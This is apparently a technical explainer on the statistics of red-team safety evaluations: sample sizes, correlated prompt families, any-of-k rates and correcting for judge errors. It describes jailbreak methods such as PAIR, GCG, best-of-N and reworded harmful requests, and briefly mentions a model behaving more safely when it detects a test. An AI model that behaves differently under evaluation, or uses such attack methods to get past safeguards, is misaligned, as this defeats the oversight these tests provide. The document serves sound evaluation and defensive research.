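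If a budget allows at most N prompts, rearranging the approximate formula gives the lowest elevated rate at which a clean result can reach the target, about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). For 100,000 prompts and a target of 0.5, this rate is 0.0014%, or one success in about 72,000 attempts. If the elevated rate is lower, a clean result on all 100,000 prompts does not halve the odds. Kaur argues that developers should support claims about harms this rare with other evidence, but does not assert that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare.

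### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

A single success is 1/r times as likely at the elevated rate, while the other n − 1 attempts still count towards safety. The likelihood ratio for exactly one success is therefore

(1/r) × ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^(n − 1).

With 520 prompts, exactly one successful attack is 1.54 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. One success therefore raises the odds of the higher rate by 54%, whereas zero successes lowers them by 23%, so one success is the stronger evidence. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where n is the number of prompts and r is the lower rate divided by p. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is 0.13%. Kaur concludes that above this rate zero successes is the stronger evidence, and that at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong as one success.

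This conclusion is easy to misread because the figure of 1.4, a ratio of logarithms, compares two results that both favour the lower rate. At an elevated rate of 1%, the developer would expect about five successes in 520 prompts, so even one success favours the lower rate of 0.5% by a factor of seven. A result with no successes favours it by a factor of 14. Kaur notes that one success favours the elevated rate only when that rate is below 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. A result with no successes therefore outweighs opposing evidence from one success only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

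One reproducible success also proves that the model can produce the harmful response, provided the judge labeled it correctly, but no number of failed attacks can rule that out.

### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites, including StrongREJECT (313 prompts), HarmBench (400) and AdvBench (520), which consist of harmful requests. At a true failure rate of 1%, seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. At 0.1%, a model would still show no failures 73% of the time on StrongREJECT and 59% of the time on AdvBench. The largest suite has 2,100 items, fewer than the 2,995 needed at that rate. At 0.001%, it would have to be about 140 times as large.

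The suites do worse at comparing models. Their chances of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% range from 15% to 59%, so none reaches 80%.

In the audit, Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of items from each suite, so the results do not rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight suites do not measure attack success. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The results for the other six are still useful because any set of 520 independent prompts has the same statistical limits.

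### Do the assumptions hold?

Kaur's formulas assume that the trials are independent, so zero successes is weaker evidence of safety when the prompts are related. If 300 prompts consist of 30 attacks, each worded ten ways, and all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Real prompt sets usually fall between these extremes.

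The assumption of a single fixed rate matters less for the calculation. If prompts have different probabilities of success, zero successes are no more likely than if every prompt had the average probability, so the rule of three still gives a valid upper limit on the average. But a few prompts can succeed often even when the average is low. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no safety failures in three responses, while several prompts produced failures in all three.

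Attackers can also search for wordings that are more likely to work. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to create jailbreaks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful response about once in eight million attempts. For the rewording that most often produced a harmful response, the estimate was 28%. A test that found no harmful responses to the original wording would have been accurate, but of little use against someone who tried a few others.

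The choice of r has a large effect only when the two rates are close. With an elevated rate of 1%, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts when the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 77 when it is 0.1%, and 687 when it is 0.9%. Lowering the acceptable rate from 0.5% to zero would only halve the number of prompts needed.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only two rates. A clean result on 520 prompts barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, but it is about 110 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. A developer who had no idea whether the rate was nearer 1% or 0.1% would learn a great deal from it. Kaur's boundary therefore applies to distinguishing between similar low rates, and a test that doesn't meet it can still rule out much higher ones.

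### Better attacks instead of more prompts

Kaur addresses the boundary by using attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model with probability q₁ and an acceptable one with probability q₀. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed prompt set and per-prompt success rates of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a successful attack.

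A failed campaign is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable when the campaign breaks unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. If it breaks both kinds equally often, a failure provides no evidence, however high the success rate.

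The argument is sound, but the probabilities are hard to obtain. Kaur's figures are illustrations, and measuring q₁ requires a reference model known to be unsafe. Even ten successes in ten campaigns against such a model would only show, with 95% confidence, that q₁ is above 74%. Measuring q₀ requires a model already known to be acceptable, but the test is supposed to establish whether a model is acceptable. The estimate of q₁ may also be too high for the real target if the target behaves more safely when it detects a test.

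If an expert adapts a hundred prompts one after another, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

Importance sampling is another way to learn more from each response. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the chance of harm on a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that the altered model produces 100 times as often as the original does counts as one hundredth of a success. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include a success only about 5% of the time.

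The check on those estimates was weakest for the rarest harms, because it used only 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that yields one success on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers of a closed model don't have.

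## Adjusting for repeated samples and related prompts

Suppose the developer sends each of the 200 prompts to the old version five times and gets 40 harmful responses out of 1,000. The attack success rate is still 4%, but the Wilson interval is now 3.0% to 5.4%, less than half as wide as the 2.0% to 7.7% for 8 out of 200. This interval is too narrow for the wider population of prompts unless every prompt is equally likely to succeed. Five responses to one prompt test the same attack five times, so they help little in predicting how other attacks would do.

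Related prompts cause the same problem, for example when one jailbreak template wraps 20 different requests. The same correction works for both.

### When more responses per prompt stop helping

Let B be the variance of the prompts' true success probabilities, and let W be the average variance of a single response around its own prompt's probability. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

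(B + W/K)/n.

Miller derives this split from the law of total variance. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the W part, while adding prompts shrinks both parts. Once W/K is small compared with B, further responses barely narrow the interval.

In all three imaginary prompt sets from the first section, B + W is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, but the split between B and W differs.

| Make-up of the 200 prompts | B as a share of B + W | Standard error, 1 response each | 5 responses | 20 responses | Unlimited |
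|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 always succeed, 192 never do | 100% | 1.4 points | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 16 succeed half the time, 184 never do | 48% | 1.4 points | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All 200 succeed 4% of the time | 0% | 1.4 points | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The 1,000 responses are equivalent to 200 independent trials in the first row, about 340 in the middle row, and 1,000 in the last row.

In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so W is 1/6 and B is 1/12. Two responses per question then cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many responses are sampled.

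An even spread of success rates implies an average of 50% and fits most safety sets poorly. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B never gave a harmful response to 26% of the requests, and Olmo 3 7B, another small open model, never gave one to 82%. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each against GPT-4o. The success rates clustered near zero, with another group of attacks at higher rates.

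A Beta distribution can describe such sets better. If the prompts' success probabilities follow Beta(a, b), the ratio W/B is a + b, which is 2 for Miller's even spread. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Beta distributions to 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. The fitted parameters imply ratios from 0.6 to 16.7, so repeated sampling could cut the variance by at most 38% to 94%, depending on the combination. In these attempts, both the attacking program and the target added fresh randomness. With fixed wording, W would probably be smaller and repeats less useful.

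A developer can measure the split with a pilot of a few responses per prompt. The steps are:

1. Compute each prompt's own success rate, rᵢ.
2. Divide the standard deviation of these rates by √n. This is the standard error of the overall rate, and it is valid whatever the split.
3. Estimate W as the average of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) × K/(K − 1).
4. Subtract W/K from the variance of the rates to estimate B.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions, because a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. This advice is for labelling individual prompts correctly. In an overall rate, errors on individual prompts partly cancel, and even ten responses per prompt do not change B.

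Miller advises against removing W by lowering the temperature to zero. In his true-or-false example, doing so turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which triples B. It can also bias the rate. If every prompt succeeds 4% of the time at the normal temperature, the most likely response to each is probably a refusal, and a test at temperature zero could produce no successes.

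### Families of prompts and the design effect

Attack prompts often come in families, such as one template applied to many requests, or translations and paraphrases of one request. Results within a family tend to agree, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. It is 0 if results don't depend on the family and 1 if all the prompts in a family succeed or fail together.

Take a family of m prompts whose results each have variance v. If they were independent, their total would have variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The last factor is the design effect:

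design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective number of prompts is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Repeated responses are a special case where each family is a single prompt and m equals K.

The next table applies this to 200 prompts made from ten templates with 20 requests each. The intervals use Wilson's formula with the effective sample size in place of 200.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | 95% interval for a measured rate of 4% |
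|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 0.04 | 1.8 | 114 | 1.7% to 9.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 69 | 1.3% to 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 30 | 0.8% to 17.7% |
| 0.74 | 15.1 | 13 | 0.4% to 28.2% |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 cuts the effective number of prompts by two-thirds. Adding requests to the same templates soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. With ten templates and ρ = 0.3, the maximum is 33, and the 200 prompts are already equivalent to 30 independent ones.

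The correction is needed only for claims about templates in general, so a developer who only wants to know about these ten can treat them as fixed. That is often better when there are few templates. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, came with only three: roleplay, logical appeal and authority endorsement. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* recommends reporting the success rate for each variant, the mean, the highest rate, and the share of prompts that at least one variant breaks. With three templates, those figures are more useful than an interval for all the templates anyone might write.

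A prompt can also belong to two families at once. If all ten templates wrap the same 20 requests, each prompt shares its template with some prompts and its request with others. The usual remedy is to compute the variance once with templates as the families and once with requests as the families, add the two, and subtract the ordinary variance.

### Estimating the error from the results

Developers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can estimate the inflated error directly. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For family f, with m_f prompts and s_f successes, the expected number of successes is m_f times the overall rate r. The formula squares each family's departure from this number and adds up the squares:

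SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (s_f − m_f r)²).

Suppose all 8 successes against the old version come from one of the ten templates. The expected number per template is 0.8, so that template is 7.2 above it and the other nine are each 0.8 below. The squared differences add up to 57.6, and the standard error is √57.6/200, or 3.8 points. This is 2.7 times the ordinary 1.4 points, giving a design effect of 7.5 and an effective sample size of 27. The Wilson interval becomes 0.7% to 18.8%. If the developer also sampled several responses per prompt, grouping them all by template accounts for dependence between responses to the same prompt as well as between prompts from the same template.

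A cluster bootstrap makes the same adjustment by simulation. Each round draws ten templates at random from the ten, with replacement, keeps all the prompts of each template drawn, and recomputes the rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the rates is the interval. Here it runs from 0% to 12%, because 35% of the rounds leave out the one successful template and very few include it more than three times.

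Both methods are unreliable with few families because they estimate variation only from the families tested. Suppose one template in 20 breaks the model and the rest never do. A random sample of ten templates will miss every one that works 60% of the time. Both methods then give a standard error of zero, as Wald's does when there are no successes. The standard error can also be too small without being zero. If the 8 successes fall in eight different templates, the clustered standard error is only 0.6 points, less than half the ordinary one, but that even spread may be due to chance.

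Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered evaluations and found that neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals reached their stated coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, did so. They generated the data from that same model, which gave it an advantage.

### How large the correction is on real benchmarks

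Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. The MGSM ratio implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of the same question.

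Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics problem by filling in a template. A small mathematics model answered the variants. Qiu varied the number of templates in a test set and drew 1,000 sets for each number, all with 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty.

| Make-up of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
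|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about equally wide while the true spread more than tripled, so with ten templates they did not contain the true score half the time. A little of this contrast is specific to the experiment, because the sets of 100 templates used up much of a limited pool, which made their scores unusually stable. For ten templates from a much larger pool, Qiu would widen the interval by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.5.

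Qiu also tested estimating ρ from other data when there are few families. On the concentrated sets, Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot on separate questions and multiplied the interval's width by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu estimated ρ from earlier systems' published results. The correction brought coverage to 94% or 95%, even when all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository. The cluster bootstrap's coverage in that case was zero because it had only one repository to resample.

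These benchmarks test capability, and neither Miller nor Qiu measured ρ on attack prompts. The formula still applies to attack prompts because it depends only on how the tester draws them, but the values of ρ do not carry over. ρ differed even between these two benchmarks, at 0.74 for templates and about 0.04 for repositories, and jailbreak families could fall anywhere in this range. A template that switches off refusals would make ρ high, whereas paraphrases may have a low ρ, because the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried changed a request's success probability so much. A developer can estimate ρ from tests of earlier versions on similar families, though Qiu warns that it also differs between models.

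Some groupings don't need this correction. Qiu found that when the selection of subjects and difficulty levels changed between test sets, ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time, but keeping the selection the same raised coverage to 99%. A developer who keeps the same proportions of harm categories in every test doesn't need to treat each category as a family.

### A jailbreak study that pools its runs

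Monteuuis and colleagues counted five runs of each prompt as separate trials, so the 1,000 prompts given in their appendix would make 5,000 trials. When discussing random seeds, however, they mention a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", which would make 50. The rates they quote in the main text (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 trials, though this could be a coincidence.

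We can estimate how the confidence interval would change for PAIR, whose success rate fell to 80% when a success required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

| Correlation between runs of the same prompt | Interval with 1,000 prompts | Interval with 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (the published method) | 78.9% to 81.1% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 78.0% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 92.6% |
| ρ = 1 | 77.4% to 82.4% | 49.0% to 94.3% |

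With five runs the design effect cannot exceed 5, so the correct interval is at most about 2.2 times as wide as the uncorrected one. The true ρ is probably between the extremes, because each seed reruns the attack and the results vary between seeds. With 1,000 prompts the correction would hardly affect the paper's conclusions, which rest on differences of 12 points or more. With 10 prompts, even the uncorrected interval is about 22 points wide, and the small number of prompts is a bigger problem than the pooling.

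### Intervals for any-of-k rates

An any-of-k rate needs different treatment because a prompt's chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is not proportional to p. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. At k = 100, doubling p from 1% to 2% raises the chance from 63% to 87%, while doubling p from 10% to 20% barely changes it. Putting the average p into the formula therefore overestimates the any-of-k rate whenever p differs between prompts.

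Putting each prompt's measured rate into the formula tends to give an answer that is too low. If a prompt's true success probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will produce no successes. The measured rate is then zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of any success in 1,000 attempts, although the true chance is over 99.9%.

The simplest sound method is to make exactly k attempts on every prompt and record whether any succeeded. Each prompt then has a single yes-or-no result, and the Wilson interval applies with n equal to the number of prompts rather than the number of responses. If 16 of 200 prompts succeed at least once in ten attempts, the any-of-10 rate is 8% and the interval is 5.0% to 12.6%, the same as for 16 successes in 200 single attempts.

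If the developer has made N attempts on each prompt, with N larger than k, all of them can contribute. For a prompt with c successes, the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success is

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 10, this is 76%, whereas the simple formula with p = 10% gives 65%. The any-of-k rate is the average of these shares over the prompts. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, which is adequate when there are many prompts and the rate is not close to 0% or 100%.

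Related prompts still need a correction, but widening intervals by the design effect, which works for single-attempt rates, may not be enough for rates based on several attempts. When Qiu scored problems by whether any of 16 attempts was right, the widened intervals reached only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

Judge errors also accumulate as k grows. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with independent probability f, the chance of at least one false success in k harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 1% and k = 100, that chance is 63%. None of the intervals above accounts for these judge errors.

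### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, which is more than most developers can afford to test on every prompt. Feng and colleagues extrapolate from a smaller test. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution across requests and fit a and b by maximum likelihood to the number of successes on each request. The share of requests that survive N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−a). If A(n) is the measured any-of-n rate, the prediction for a larger number of attempts is

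A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^a.

Suppose 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and a is 0.5. With 1,000 attempts, the share that never succeeds shrinks by a factor of √10, from 40% to about 13%, so about 87% succeed at least once.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. They then predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple method that uses each request's measured rate. One combination, which resembles the running example, used random changes to spelling and capitalisation against Llama 3.1 8B. Its average success rate was about 3% per attempt, according to the fitted distribution. Over 1,000 attempts, 88% of requests succeeded at least once, and the method's prediction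 was 89%.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the same spelling changes had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, after one attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. The ranking of two versions of a model could change in the same way.

Feng and colleagues calculate an interval by putting each end of the 95% range for *a* into the prediction formula. If *a* has a standard error of 0.05 in the example above, the interval is 84% to 90%. This treats the 60% as exact, although with 159 requests it has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. Including that error widens the interval to about 83% to 91%, even if the two errors are independent. A safer method is to resample whole requests, or whole families if the requests are related, and refit the model each time.

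The prediction also depends on the Beta assumption, which passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. The remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test. In the worst case, the prediction was 83% and the true figure was 89%. Freenor and colleagues suggest a mixture of Beta distributions for attacks that fall into distinct groups.

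All 12 true rates at 1,000 attempts were above 70%, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-defended models, where many requests may never succeed. A plain Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some share of requests never succeeds, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish those requests from ones that succeed once in 100,000 attempts. The distinction hardly matters at 1,000 attempts, when 99% of the once-in-100,000 requests would still not have succeeded, but it matters at a million, when nearly all of them would have.

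## Checking the judge and the test conditions

The intervals so far assume that the judge labels every response correctly and that the developer tested both versions the same way. If either assumption fails, the measured rate can double even though the model hasn't changed.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmless. The measured rate adds the judge's correct detections to its false positives:

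measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the measured rate is 3% + 0.87 × true rate. A measured 4% then means a true rate of about 1.1%, and a measured 8% means about 5.7%, so when the measured rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the true rate rises fivefold. In the running example, about 6 of the old version's 8 successes and about 6 of the new version's 16 would be false positives.

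At low attack success rates, the judge's specificity matters much more than its sensitivity because nearly all responses are harmless. With a true rate of 1.1%, a one-point fall in specificity adds 0.99 points to the measured rate, while a ten-point fall in sensitivity removes only 0.11 points. If specificity were 97% on the old version's responses and 93% on the new version's, the measured rate would rise from 4% to 8% with no change in the true rate.

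Judges can be far less accurate than this on jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scored eight open models with a group of language-model judges. On a human-labelled sample, the judges missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, partly because the researchers had tuned them to miss as little as possible. With those error rates, no measured rate could fall below 37.9%, yet the benchmark's overall rates were 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% under attack. So the judges must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, perhaps because the sample contained more borderline cases. Correcting the benchmark's results with the sample's error rates would give negative attack success rates.

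### Correcting the rate

Solving the relation for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. A small J magnifies every error in the measured rate. The estimate can also be negative, as it is here for any measured rate below 3%, and the developer then reports 0%.

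*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation in reverse to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate. For the judge above, a 2% limit on the true rate becomes a 4.7% limit on the measured rate.

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, which is a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. If r is the measured rate on n prompts, p the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

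[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Suppose the judge correctly classifies 194 of 200 labelled harmless responses and 90 of 100 harmful ones. Its specificity is then 97% with a standard error of 1.2 points, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points either way. That is large compared with a measured rate of 4%. This uncertainty helps raise the standard error of the old version's rate from 1.4 to 2.1 points. Even with unlimited attack prompts, the rate would still have a margin of 2.7 points either way with this calibration sample.

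The full interval also adds a few imaginary results to each count, much as Agresti-Coull does, and shifts the centre slightly.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 4% | 8% |
| Wilson interval, ignoring judge errors | 2.0% to 7.7% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| Corrected rate | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Interval from Lee and colleagues | 0% to 6.0% | 0.8% to 11.5% |

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with a weaker judge, which had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Each simulated test had 1,000 responses and 200 calibration labels. Intervals that ignored judge errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time for true rates from 0% to 100%.

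The formula also shows which labels to collect. When attacks rarely succeed, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters. In this example, the researchers' rule for dividing a labelling budget would mean labelling about 13 harmless responses for every harmful one.

But the developer could skip the correction and have people read the old version's 200 responses. That takes no more labels than measuring the specificity did, and if the true rate is 1.1%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 2.1 with the correction. Lee and colleagues compare the correction with direct labelling for a fixed number of human labels and find that the correction does best when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to beat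 direct labelling. At low attack success rates, the correction beats direct labelling only if the judge's false-positive rate is below roughly the true rate.

The correction is more attractive if one calibration sample can serve many versions. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, most of the uncertainty about specificity also cancels out of the comparison. The corrected difference is then the measured difference divided by J, or 4/0.87 = 4.6 points, and a small error in the specificity estimate barely changes it. However, the judge's error rates may differ between versions.

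### When the judge's errors differ between versions

A comparison between two systems can still be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, and 76% and 84% on the second.

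In one reported case, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often misclassified as harmful compliance, although they rarely made this error on other models.

Correcting the rate with error rates from another version does not solve the problem. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the remaining bias in large samples:

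bias = [p × (rise in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (fall in specificity)] / J,

where p is the true rate and J comes from the calibration sample. If specificity falls from 97% to 96% on the new version, the measured rate rises by 0.99 points and the corrected rate by 1.14 points, because the correction divides the error by 0.87. A true rate of 1.1% then looks like 2.3%.

Changes in length and style are plausible causes. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether AI agents had completed web tasks. Sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the agents' records and 18% to 48% on the longest third, though length may not have been the only reason for the difference. For jailbreaks, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) warns that language-model judges can react to a refusal sentence and miss what follows. A new version that apologises before complying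 could therefore seem safer than the old one.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of sharing one calibration sample between two models. In one set of simulations, the models' true accuracies differed by 5 points and the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model. When J was 0.6 on the second, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than no correction did. Fiedler also compared two real models on biology questions, where one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. There, a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

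Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is compatible with zero. This check is necessary but weak, because a small calibration sample may be compatible with both zero and a difference large enough to matter. With 200 harmless responses labelled for each version, the difference in specificity has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, nearly as large as the rise from 4% to 8%.

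A random audit of each version avoids the assumption. People label a random sample of that version's responses, chosen with known probabilities. The developer starts with the average rate predicted from the judge's verdicts, then adds the average error found in the audit, weighting each error by one over its probability of selection. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, because the audit measures the judge's errors on the same responses that the developer is scoring.

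Ameur and colleagues compared the two methods on a partly artificial benchmark of four agents. The shared correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. With a random audit, the bias was below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. The shared correction's poor results depend on how strongly the judge's errors varied in this benchmark. The audit's bias would be low elsewhere too, because the audited cases are selected at random.

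They also recommend auditing responses more heavily where the outcome is less certain. When attacks rarely succeed, these are usually the responses the judge has flagged. The running example has only 24 flagged responses, so people can read them all.

Reading the flagged responses gives the judge's precision, the share of them that are truly harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* suggests multiplying the measured rate by precision to remove false positives. Precision depends on the true rate as well as on the judge, so developers must measure it separately for each version. With the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 97% used above, precision would be about 26% for the old version and 65% for the new one. The method also leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed, so it works badly for judges with low sensitivity.

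### What changes when the judge changes

Replacing the judge can change the attack success rate more than replacing the model. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 25 attack categories from Garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. They scored each of the roughly 23,000 saved responses twice, once with Garak's judges, which mostly look for set phrases and patterns, and once with a language model.

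Garak's judges and the first language model disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. In a category of misleading claims, they disagreed on 97%. A third judge, another language model with more detailed instructions, agreed with Garak's judges on 72% of responses in the 22 categories and with the first language model on 89%. Garak's judges still did better in four categories.

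Erez and colleagues report that the choice of judge can move an attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case because they treat every disagreement as an error in the same direction, whereas false positives and missed successes partly cancel in an overall rate. They define "accuracy" as agreement with the third judge. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with that judge on 93% of them. The judge had wrongly flagged 10 responses as successful attacks and missed 4 successes, so even this judge would be too inaccurate to measure an attack success rate of 4%.

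A change of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published test of one jailbreak on two Anthropic models. A judge that followed fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar reversals between attacks. Translation ranked first of eight attacks under their refusal-phrase judge and last under their language model judge. A trained classifier was far more lenient than the language model on translation, counting 94 successes in 150 cases. But it counted none for DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of science fiction, while the language model counted 56. Because the classifier was more lenient on one attack and stricter on the other, no single adjustment would convert one judge's rates into the other's.

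False positives can change how attacks rank. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, it had the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, since one flagged response among many attempts may well be a mistake.

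### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, such as two one-shot rates for the same kind of attack. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a good estimate of its underlying quantity, which requires suitable prompts and an accurate judge. A narrow confidence interval can't establish either condition.

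The comparison between 392 attempts and one fails the first condition. Generation Exploitation made the 392 attempts by drawing eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The other method, GCG, optimised a string of gibberish over 500 steps for each request and then drew a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced.

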